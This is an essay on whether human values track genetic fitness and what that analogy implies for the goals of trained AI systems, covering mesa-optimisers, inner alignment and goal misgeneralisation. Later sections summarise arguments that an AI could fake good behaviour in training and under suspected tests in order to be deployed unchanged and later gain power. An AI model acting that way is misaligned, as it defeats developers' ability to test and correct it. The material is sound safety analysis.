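*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much skill a small code can carry. One neural network performs a task, and a much smaller one serves as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so applying it to every pair builds the large network.

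Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the new connection strengths, and then used it to rebuild the large one. After hundreds of these cycles, they measured how well a newly built large network performed before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy when newly built | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
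|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections scores about 10 per cent on both tasks. In the first row, 1,973 parameters encoded a network of 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy on digits fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the strengths were arranged, not just their typical size. In a video game called BeamRider, newly built networks played almost as well as trained ones even after compression of about 3,500-fold. For a simulated running cheetah, Shuvaev and colleagues report excellent initial performance at only 4.9-fold compression.

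Compression also changed how the cheetah moved. Ordinary training often led it to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned high rewards. With networks built from the compressed code, it ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted faster than uncompressed ones. However, a code from the digit task slowed learning on pictures of clothing, and in the photograph task the compressed networks started with higher accuracy but learned no faster.

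These experiments show that a small code can carry a specialised skill. They don't show that natural selection could find such a code, because Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout and used what each large network learned to change the next genome, which does not happen in animals. The compression is also far less than the 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold that they estimate for the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. They expect larger networks to allow greater compression because the labels grow slowly with the number of neurons. Labels for 1,000 neurons need 10 binary digits, and labels for 10 billion need 34. But the length of the labels sets only a minimum size for the code, and a brain's skills may require a much larger one.

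### Specialised structure or learned values

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a well-known defender of the view that genes fix a great deal of specialised mental structure. Tooby and Cosmides, who also defend it, hold that the mind contains many mechanisms for particular ancestral problems, such as learning a language, choosing a mate and cooperating. They argue that a learner with no built-in content would face too many possibilities. An infant who could do any of ten things at each moment would have 10 billion possible sequences of only ten actions, and no way to tell which were worth trying.

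The second view gives more weight to within-lifetime learning. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, suggested that selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, which then shape the connections between neurons. In reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm and a reward function, which marks some experiences as good and others as bad. He named Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides as representatives of the other school.

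Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also work on AI safety, developed a detailed version of this view called shard theory. When a baby tastes juice and a reward follows, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the reward. Later, the sight of juice makes the child reach for it. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence on decisions a shard. Each shard is active only in some situations, and a person's values consist of many shards that compete and bargain. Reward shapes the shards, but it need not be what the person wants, so a child can want juice without ever having thought about reward.

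According to shard theory, natural selection could alter learning and reward but could not directly specify values, because values form only after birth. Critics object that selection doesn't act directly on eyes either. It changes genes, which affect the eye only through a long and obscure process of development, yet eyes evolved. The best reply is that eyes develop in much the same way in everyone, so a mutation has a repeatable effect, whereas learned ideas vary with experience. That reply is weaker for things everyone encounters, such as parents, food and faces, because a mutation that changed how people respond to these could have had much the same effect in every generation.

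Faces provide some of the best evidence for inherited structure. Zador reports that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, a preference they cannot have learned from earlier rewards for looking at faces. But the individuals an animal recognises depend on which ones it meets. Zador describes a similar division in rats, which begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, using an innate capacity to learn the map's contents.

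Food preferences also show both influences. Newborns respond with pleasure to a drop of sugar water and grimace at a bitter one, before they could have learned what is nutritious. Yet many adults love coffee, and people in different countries enjoy dishes that others find disgusting. In laboratory experiments, rats come to prefer an arbitrary flavour if sugar enters their stomachs whenever they drink it. The reward depends on the sugar's effects after it reaches the stomach, and experience determines which flavour the rats seek.

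Evidence from adult brains is harder to use, because a circuit found in every adult may still owe its form to learning. Artificial networks can develop edge detectors from unlabelled images, so the specialised edge-detecting circuits in adult brains are not clear evidence for the first view.

The two views also overlap. Tooby and Cosmides count specialised learning systems, and default preferences that experience adjusts, among the products of selection. Byrnes's reward function would itself be an elaborate inherited structure. The remaining disagreement is about complex values such as fairness or loyalty, and the evidence from faces and flavours does not settle it. An inborn interest in faces makes it easier to learn to care about particular people, but it is not itself a concern for their welfare.

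### From ripe fruit to ice cream

Sweetness was a proxy for calories, meaning the two went together in the conditions where selection took place. Several steps connect that ancestral link to a modern child's love of ice cream, and selection could affect some of them much more directly than others.

| Step | What happens | What selection could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral diet | Sweet foods, such as ripe fruit and honey, supply scarce calories | Not the link between sugar and calories, which made some variants fitter than others |
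| Receptor | Proteins on the tongue respond to sugar | The proteins, through the genes that encode them |
| Reward | The brain treats the signal as good, especially when the person is hungry | The strength of the reward and the effect of hunger |
| Learning | The brain connects the reward with a food's look, name and texture | How fast people learn and what they notice, but not which foods they meet |
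| Liking for ice cream | The child asks for ice cream, and prefers it frozen | Nothing specific to ice cream, which no ancestor had eaten |

A simple model of reward learning makes the last steps more precise. Let *V* be how good the child expects a food to be and *r* the reward from eating it. After each serving,

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and frozen ice cream gives a reward of 10. Starting from 0, the child's expectation rises to 3 after one serving, 5.1 after two and about 6.6 after three. If melted ice cream gives a reward of only 4, three servings of that raise the expectation to about 2.6. The child has learned to prefer frozen ice cream, although no gene refers to ice cream in either form.

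Genes influence *r* and *α*, so selection could still change how much people like ice cream. But a mutation that halved the reward for sweetness would also make ripe fruit half as attractive. Removing only the liking for ice cream would require a mutation that affected something distinctive about it, such as the combination of sugar, fat and cold.

Both views of the mind are consistent with this account. On the first, ice cream triggers an inherited food-preference mechanism that experience has adjusted. On the second, the liking for ice cream is a learned value that grew from an inherited reward. On both views, selection acted on the response to sugar, and the desire for ice cream formed within one lifetime.

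### Why fitness is hard to encode as a goal

The tongue has receptors that detect sugar, but no sense organ detects the spread of one's genes. A person can learn the concept of genetic fitness, but which brain cells come to represent it depends on what else that person has learned. To make people value genetic fitness, a gene that guides the growth of an embryo's brain would have to connect reward to cells that do not yet represent it. Moreover, Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964. A mutation that made earlier people value this exact concept would have had no effect, because nobody had the concept, so selection could not have favoured it.

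Timing is a further obstacle, because a brain whose only reward was reproductive success would have almost nothing to learn from during childhood. The number of a person's surviving grandchildren becomes clear only after decades, when it is too late to try again. A sweet taste, by contrast, follows a bite within seconds, and a child can learn from thousands of bites.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that a general fitness maximiser is impossible even in principle, because it would have to work out, in any situation, what would most increase its reproduction in the long run. This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, but an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly. Deep Blue played to win even though it could not calculate every game to its end. A person could likewise decide to leave as many descendants as possible and make many mistakes along the way.

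The obstacles to encoding fitness may not fully explain why people do not pursue it, though some supporters of the learned-values view think they do. Genes can make an animal care about something without describing it in full. A duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, so its genes need not specify what she looks like. Our ancestors also did not need the modern concept of inclusive fitness to pursue something close to it. A strong wish for many children and a flourishing family would have been enough, and they could certainly think about children and relatives.

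Many people wish for descendants, but that wish often gives way to others. A likely reason is that it would once have added little. Without reliable contraception, sexual desire led to children whether or not anyone planned them, and affection for babies helped keep them alive. If a wish for descendants had raised the number of surviving children by 1 per cent, but bad plans based on it had lowered the number by 2 per cent, selection would have worked against it. The wish would then be rare even if genes could easily produce it.

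The limits of the genome also cannot explain why most people who understand genetic fitness do not make it their goal. People can adopt abstract goals. Some work for the benefit of strangers who will live thousands of years from now, although no reward from those strangers could have reinforced the effort. They came to this aim through culture and reasoning, starting from things they already cared about. Someone could adopt genetic fitness as an aim in the same way, but most people see no reason to, because they do not value their children for the number of gene copies the children carry.

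## Whether human values track genetic fitness

People who disagree about whether humans pursue genetic fitness are often discussing different claims. There are at least four, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| People consciously seek genetic fitness | What they choose when fitness conflicts with their other aims |
| People value things close to fitness, such as children and kin | What they care about for its own sake |
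| People's behaviour raises their fitness | How many descendants they leave, compared with how many they could have left |
| The human species has flourished | How numerous it is and how long it lasts |

The number of children people have can differ from the number they want. A couple without contraception may have eight children without planning any of them, and someone who wants descendants above all else may die childless.

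### Imaginary offers and real choices

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argues that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that calculates which places are safe and fertile, and finds them better than the enjoyment did. If the loss would make you less attractive to mates, the offer corrects for that too. Your fitness would rise, but Soares would refuse and expects you would too. In a harsher version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared only about genetic fitness should gladly accept.

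Refusing the harsher offer shows that fitness is not a person's only aim, but it could still be one aim among many. Even someone who values honesty would refuse to die so that a perfectly honest stranger could take her place. Another of Soares's questions is more revealing. If your children could move their minds into computers and leave their genomes behind, would that destroy nearly everything you value about them? If not, you value something close to fitness rather than fitness itself.

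People's actual choices also suggest that few of them have anything like genetic fitness as a goal. In the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a writer using the name TekhneMakre points out to Jacob Cannell, who disagrees with Soares, that few men are eager to donate sperm. Cannell replies that some men donate as often as they can for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children this way. TekhneMakre accepts these men as likely exceptions, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children. So a human mind can hold something like fitness as a goal.

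Soares himself raises the objection that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would already have made it. That may have been true for most of human history, but it is doubtful now, because a man who wanted to donate sperm as much as most men want sex could have hundreds of children.

### Whether human numbers show success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell says he thinks people's motives for eating or having sex hardly matter as long as the results are good for fitness. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by that standard as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence had given our ancestors desires badly at odds with reproduction, their numbers should have collapsed. He does not see the many individuals who leave no children as evidence against his view,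 because in many species only a small minority reproduce, and selection depends on such differences.

One objection is that selection does not favour large populations. TekhneMakre imagines a gene that slightly increases its carriers' reproduction, but each copy slightly reduces the reproduction of everyone in the species. The gene takes over even if the species then dies out, much as defectors took over in the prisoner's dilemma. A gene with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous, but selection would remove it.

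Cannell finds this standard absurd because it would count a gene as a complete success if it cut a population from a million to ten but was present in all ten survivors. He adds that groups and species also compete, so selection among them works against such genes. TekhneMakre answers that almost all the selection that shaped the human brain was among genes within our ancestors' populations. This seems right, and it is the relevant point if the question is what the brain was selected for. The standard is absurd only if we treat fitness as a goal of selection instead of a measure of what spreads.

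The size of the human population is also weak evidence about human motives. People developed farming and medicine largely to avoid hunger and to keep themselves and their children alive. A species that gains so much control over its surroundings will probably grow in number for a time, whatever it wants. Cannell can reply that this is enough for his argument, because what people wanted did lead to more people. That supports the claim that the species has flourished, but not that people want to spread their genes.

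Another objection is that humans are a biased test case. Selection also produced bacteria, trees and many extinct species. We learn little about what usually happens when a species becomes intelligent by observing that one of the most successful large animals has been successful. Cannell anticipates part of this objection. He argues that if intelligence often led to extinction, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built perhaps by dinosaurs or relatives of the elephant. But the absence of ruins is informative only if other species became intelligent enough to build them. If humans were the first, there would be no ruins even if nine in ten intelligent species eventually destroyed themselves.

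This objection is much weaker against Soares's argument, which does not require humans to be successful. He chooses humans because they are the only known species that can understand genetic fitness and decide whether to pursue it.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer says that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no goals for the future that humans could frustrate. TekhneMakre proposes the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but pursues another. Cannell still regards evolution as an optimiser with fitness as its objective.

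### The fall in birth rates

The claim that people's behaviour raises their fitness is the easiest to check against data. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that birth rates in most of Europe began a long fall in the later nineteenth century, typically from more than five children per mother to fewer than three by about 1970. Biologists find this fall puzzling because living standards rose over the same period, and animals usually reproduce more when they have more resources.

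The fall is now worldwide. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In the 1960s it was about 5, according to Università Cattolica's (2025) summary of a related United Nations report, and more than two-thirds of people now live in countries where it is below 2.1, the usual estimate of the rate that keeps a population stable. The world's population is still growing because past growth has left so many people of childbearing age. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

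Some economists expect the decline much sooner. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports an estimate by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that the global fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19, compared with the United Nations' projection of 2.23. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the difference is within the margin of error. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Very low rates are no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Thailand's rate, each generation is about two-fifths the size of the one before.

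The drop in births overstates the fall in reproduction, because far more children now survive. If women once had five children each and half lived to adulthood, they raised an average of 2.5 adults. A woman's two children today will almost certainly both reach adulthood. Fitness is also relative, so if every family shrank by the same proportion, nobody's fitness would change. A better test of whether human values track fitness is whether people who could afford more children have more.

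### Wealth and descendants

Human values do track genetic fitness in many small-scale and traditional societies. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes earlier research in which people with more food or property often had more children, and the link with property was clearest among men. In populations that depend more on markets, many studies find no such link, or find that wealthier people have fewer children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, for example, found that Chilean women of higher social position had fewer children.

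In 1986, Daniel Vining raised this reversal as a challenge to evolutionary accounts of behaviour. He pointed out that high-status families were not using their resources to have more children during or after the fall in birth rates (recounted in Liu and Lummaa, 2013). If people seek wealth and status because these once led to more children, then wealth and status are proxies for reproductive success, and people have kept pursuing them where the link has weakened or reversed.

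Some researchers questioned whether the link had reversed. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that bred as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. A couple with five children who can each support two of their own will have 10 grandchildren, while a couple with three children who can each support four will have 12. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and how well those children did. Modern parents might therefore be maximising their descendants after all, by having a few children and investing heavily in each.

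Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea with records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, whose descendants they followed across four generations (*Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success*, Royal Society, 2012). Small families helped descendants become richer and better educated, especially in families that already had high status. But these descendants did not have enough extra children to make up for the smaller start, so limiting the number of children reduced the total number of long-term descendants. The researchers describe small families as a strategic choice that improves the social and economic success of children and grandchildren, in a summary published by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

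This is good evidence that people in modern Sweden do not maximise their number of descendants, even unknowingly. But it covers only one prosperous country during a peaceful period. If wealth mainly protects a family line in famines or wars, the benefit might not appear in four generations of Swedes. Anyone who argues this still has to explain how a rare benefit could outweigh a loss that recurs in every generation.

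The study also shows that parental love can closely resemble a concern for fitness without being one. Parents who have two children instead of four so that both can attend university care a great deal about their children. They want their children to have good lives, and in twentieth-century Sweden that aim led to fewer descendants.

### Whether selection could restore larger families

If some people have more children than others and their children take after them, larger families should become more common. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population belongs to a group whose women have 3 children on average, while other women have 1.5, and that daughters always follow their mothers.

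| Generation | Share in the high-fertility group | Average births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.21 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.46 |

The average passes 2.1 in the third generation, or after about 90 years. The result depends heavily on how often children keep their parents' habits. If half of the group's children adopted the majority's habits, the group's share would fall from 10 to about 9 per cent in one generation, even though its members have twice as many children each.

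Real populations fall between these cases. Daughters' family sizes only modestly resemble their mothers', but in models based on the history of England and Wales, even a modest resemblance raises population growth substantially. The resemblance need not be genetic, since daughters may also learn from their mothers or share their religion. In reply to Cannell's essay, one commenter expects high-fertility communities such as the Amish to replace people who have few children. Another answers that much of the difference is cultural, so outside influence can change it faster than differences in birth rates can spread it.

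The traits that go with larger families can also change. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a review which found that, in modern Western societies, people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability tend to have fewer children, and that this pattern grew stronger during the twentieth century. But among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those with higher scores had more children. Selection must favour the same traits for many generations to change a population much, and a link that differs so much between populations may not last long enough. Selection may well be favouring a stronger desire for children, but that does not show that birth rates will recover soon.

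### How few generations have passed

One explanation for small families is adaptive lag. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes this as the idea that selection never shaped human minds to choose the best family size, and that modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

Selection has had very little time to respond. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, about two generations ago, and even the fall in European birth rates began only about six generations ago. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that strengthens the desire for children and gives its carriers 10 per cent more of them. The variant reaches only 0.18 per cent of the population after six generations, but 93 per cent after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the present mismatch about what selection would eventually produce in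 a world with contraception.

Contraception cannot fully explain the fall in fertility either. Cannell points out that ancient societies already had forms of it, and most of the fall in Europe came before the pill. Another explanation in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* is that jobs in modern economies reward skills, so parents can keep investing in each child almost without limit. On this account, people choose small families because of what they want for their children, not merely because they can have sex without conceiving.

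The mismatch shows that a desire can serve reproduction reliably for thousands of generations and stop doing so within a few. Selection can correct the desire later, but only as people with different desires leave more descendants, and by then people may have changed their conditions again. Whether this is a useful guide to AI depends partly on whether training can correct a system faster.

### What an evolutionary origin implies for values

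Even if people do not pursue fitness, selection has influenced what they care about. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, this gives us reason to doubt our values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments treat selection like the pill, as a cause of our values that did not depend on whether they were correct.

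In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street turned this worry into a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some things are right or good independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists have to explain how selection's influence on our values relates to these truths. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. If there is a relation, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to care for their children left more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct.

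Street's argument requires only that selection had a large influence on which values seem obvious to us, not that people maximise fitness. She concludes that realism about value is false, and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. On this view, values are comparable to table manners. Learning that table manners have an accidental history does not show that we are wrong about them, because only our attitudes and customs make them correct.

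Realists such as David Enoch reply that a third factor could connect our values with the truth. If survival is generally good, then selection, by favouring creatures whose values promoted survival, gave them values that are at least roughly correct. The match would not be a coincidence, even though moral truth itself had no effect on who survived. Critics object that this reply assumes survival is good, which is the sort of belief selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Realists can answer that we can't check any of our faculties without relying on some of them, as when we use our eyes to test our eyesight. That answer justifies starting from moral beliefs that seem secure, but it gives no independent evidence that they are true. It also works better for broad values, such as the badness of pain, than for values whose only apparent support is that they helped our ancestors.

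More limited debunking arguments may therefore be more persuasive. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the view that we should each care only about ourselves, but not the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, since there is no obvious reason why selection would have favoured the latter. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against giving humans special moral importance. These arguments depend on accurate evolutionary history, because their proponents must show that selection explains the value they reject and does not equally explain the value they would replace it with.

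### Choosing values for AI

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the question of which values AI systems should act on. A common answer is human preferences. However, if selection gave people a bias in favour of their own group, a system that faithfully served their preferences would serve that bias too. A fair procedure, such as a vote, does not avoid the problem. If people excluded the interests of conscious machines from the vote only because our ancestors had no machines to cooperate with, a debunking argument would count against that exclusion. One could instead tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, but a sufficiently ambitious debunking argument would also apply to the judgement that this is the right instruction.

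Debunking arguments can matter even if they are unsound. An engineer who has some reason to think that one succeeds should have less confidence in the value it targets, and she still has to decide what to do while uncertain. Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which moral views are like parties whose influence depends on their plausibility. A debunking argument would reduce a view's influence, but not necessarily to zero.

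A capable AI system might also come across these debunking arguments on its own. Dale and Saad warn that if this first happened after training, the system might change values that its developers had thought were settled. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because the facts and methods of reasoning behind them are spread throughout human knowledge. Training a system to accept a few good debunking arguments is also risky. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling might reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

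These are predictions about systems that can revise their own values, and Dale and Saad offer no experiments to support them. Choosing values is a more immediate problem. If our evolutionary history gives us reason to doubt some human values, then a system could match human preferences perfectly and still act on the wrong values.

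## The argument from human evolution to the goals of trained AI

Some writers on AI risk use human evolution to predict what trained AI systems will want. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in humans.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
4. Therefore, a trained AI system will not pursue its training objective.

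The first premise is defensible if it means only that human traits spread because they helped genes to spread. Kaj Sotala objects in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the premise confuses a measure with a target. The second premise is true of what most people consciously want. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, replies that selection favours the spread of traits, not of DNA molecules. An animal that kept ten copies of its genome in every cell would have more DNA but no more descendants. On this view, parents who want to pass on some of their traits already want something close to what selection favoured. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer in *A lot of people want kids* that people care about proxies, not about genes themselves. The two sides disagree about how far people's goals are from what selection favoured,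 but neither thinks they match exactly.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise and how strong a conclusion the argument supports. People draw at least three conclusions from it, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a system whose goal differs from the training objective | A single clear case |
| It is hard to predict which goal training will produce | Cases in which people who knew the training conditions well could not foresee the result |
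| A different goal is the default result of training | Evidence of how often this happens under conditions like those of AI training |

Even the third conclusion does not imply disaster, because a goal can differ from the training objective without causing harm. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares further claims that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* attributes another argument from evolution to Dan Hendrycks, that selection among competing AI systems will make them selfish. This argument is about the effects of competition among AI systems, not about what one round of training produces.

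### From human desires to mesa-optimisers

In essays from 2007, Yudkowsky used the gap between fitness and desire largely to explain human psychology. People who worried about AI then asked whether a computer search could produce a similar gap. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the term "optimization daemon", for an optimiser that appears inside another optimisation process, came from discussions of humans and evolution. They replaced the term in 2019 because they thought it made such systems sound too human.

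In their terms, a base optimiser is the process that searches for a good system, such as gradient descent. If the system it finds also searches for options that score well on some objective, that system is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"). The first search selects for the base objective, and the second scores its options by the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

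In the evolutionary case, selection is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. Most organisms are not mesa-optimisers. A plant, for example, grows towards light without comparing plans, because selection favoured that response. People do compare plans, which lets them do things no ancestor did, such as build computers. They judge those plans by their own objectives, so a couple who decide not to have children may be planning very competently while doing badly by the standard of selection.

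Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Inner alignment fails if, for example, a company rewards a system for accurate answers and the system comes to value sounding confident. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. It fails if the company rewards the system for pleasing customers when the company wants them to be well informed.

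They write in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and that it serves to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to prove that such a mismatch can exist. Their paper's main argument does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues that people crave ice cream and Doritos although evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, and that AI systems trained to be helpful and honest could likewise develop strange goals that lead to dangerous behaviour in new environments. The book also mentions sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar without supplying the calories that made the taste useful. It describes the link between training and an AI's eventual desires as "complicated,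 unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle", and calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The claim about predictability is a strong form of the second conclusion, and the claim about alignment goes beyond the third.

### Many goals fit the same training data

The underlying claim does not depend on the comparison with evolution. Good performance in training shows that a system does the right things in the training environment, but not why it does them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things get the same score. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

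Both goals fit the training data equally well, so inductive bias must determine which one the network learns. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes training as roughly a Bayesian update, in which networks with random parameters supply the prior. Suppose this prior makes "go to red things" eight times as probable as "go to doors". A network with either goal is equally likely to do well in a maze with a red door, so the odds remain 8 to 1 however many such mazes are used in training.

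If the developer now adds mazes with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, an agent that seeks doors might succeed in 90 per cent of them, while one that seeks red things might reach the door by chance in 10 per cent. Each success would then multiply the odds that the agent seeks doors by 9, so two successes would turn odds of 8 to 1 against into about 10 to 1 in favour. A few of these mazes can distinguish the two goals, which a million mazes with red doors could not. But to choose them, the developer has to notice that all the doors have been red.

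Similarly, selection had little chance to separate a taste for sweetness from a taste for energy before low-calorie sweeteners such as sucralose existed.

The wrong goals that fit the data far outnumber the right one, but this doesn't show that training will probably produce a wrong one, because the goals may not be equally likely. Suppose one intended goal and 999 unintended ones fit the data, and that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 10 bits to describe and each of the others takes 25, the intended goal has a probability of about 97 per cent. If it takes 20 bits instead, its probability is about 3 per cent, even though the number of wrong goals is the same.

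*Scheming AIs* uses a more careful argument of this kind. Suppose a system understands that it is in training and wants something it could get more of by gaining power later. It might perform well so that its developers deploy it without changing its goals. A much wider variety of goals would motivate this strategy than would lead directly to good performance. *Scheming AIs* gives a probability of about 25 per cent that standard training would produce such behaviour in a somewhat better-than-human system that is aware of its situation and has coherent goals. It also warns that counting goals can neglect the selection pressures in training. For example, a scheming system has to work out when to cooperate, and this extra effort may make it perform worse than a system that simply wants to do the task.

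The simplest goal that fits the data may be the wrong one. In the maze, a colour may be easier for a network to represent than a door. The bias towards simple functions is therefore an objection to the claim that training produces goals haphazardly, but it is not evidence that training produces good ones. To judge whether it does, we would have to know what is simple for the network to represent and which examples it was trained on.

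### What developers can do that selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI training differs from evolution in ways that make the outlook better. His most basic point is that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to produce systems that behave well in them. He adds that developers can

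- observe a system in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to make it fail
- shape an individual mind in detail during training, where selection had to choose among genomes
- look inside the system, at least to a limited extent
- avoid rewarding a general desire to multiply or gain power, which evolution rewarded strongly.

Jeremy Gillen, who thinks MacAskill misread the book, replies that these points concern the whole research process, while the evolutionary analogy concerns a single training run. In his reading, the analogy and some examples from AI show only that the relation between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book then adds that some complications are hard to detect and correct, and that others appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built other systems. Its extreme conclusion depends on these extra premises. To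 refute it, MacAskill would have to show that his four tools can deal with the hidden complications.

This is a fair point about the structure of the book's argument, but it does not answer all four differences. Testing and inspection mostly help developers decide what to do after a run or partway through it. But detailed shaping happens within every run, because gradient descent corrects each parameter separately. The choice of what to reward also determines what a run selects for. A critic of Gillen's reply adds that if the analogy covers only an uninterrupted run, people who use it must explain how it applies to actual development, in which developers keep examining results and making changes.

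Even varied tests cannot fully show how an AI would behave if it had many more options. A chatbot can do little except write, while a much more capable system might be able to take control of laboratories, factories or weapons. This is the important shift, and it resembles the one humans went through when they moved from foraging to industry. Developers cannot safely give a system real power to see what it does with it. They could fake an opportunity, but a capable system might not believe it, just as a person would not believe an offer to become emperor of the galaxy. The system described in *Scheming AIs* would also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

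However, training might still give a system good goals even if no test can confirm it. The differences MacAskill identifies are therefore good reasons not to infer directly from evolution's failure that AI developers will fail, but they do not show that developers will succeed.

### Genomes and brains

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a different objection to the third premise. Evolution produces genomes, which give rise to brains through growth and learning, whereas a training run directly produces the network that will act. Designing a genome is more like choosing a network's architecture and the settings of its learning process, then leaving it to learn from whatever it encounters. This method would probably fail to give an AI system a particular goal, but developers do not use it.

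On this view, evolution failed to create fitness maximisers because genomes cannot reliably specify such an abstract goal, not because selection is bad at instilling goals. Brains that want to maximise fitness are possible, and a process that adjusted brains directly might find them. The human example would then be extremely weak evidence about gradient descent.

The objection is partly right, but the limits of the genome do not explain why even a simple wish for descendants so often gives way to other desires. Simpler proxies probably worked well enough, and the same could happen in AI training. Gradient descent can give a network a detailed concept of what its developers want, but it puts no pressure on the network to base its choices on that concept if something simpler earns the same reward.

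Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way but draw a gloomier conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they suggest that the small genome helped to make people kind. Our ancestors gained by seeming to be good friends. A genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest solution was often to build creatures that really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a network, which can then produce friendly words without friendship behind them. A network trained to predict human text also has a different task from our ancestors. It can learn to predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

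This is a speculative reason why training might not reproduce human kindness. It depends on genuine concern being simpler than pretence for a genome but not for a network, which nobody has measured. It also makes the original analogy less useful, because if gradient descent differs enough from selection to lose the good outcomes of human evolution, we cannot assume that it would reproduce the bad ones.

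### Selective breeding

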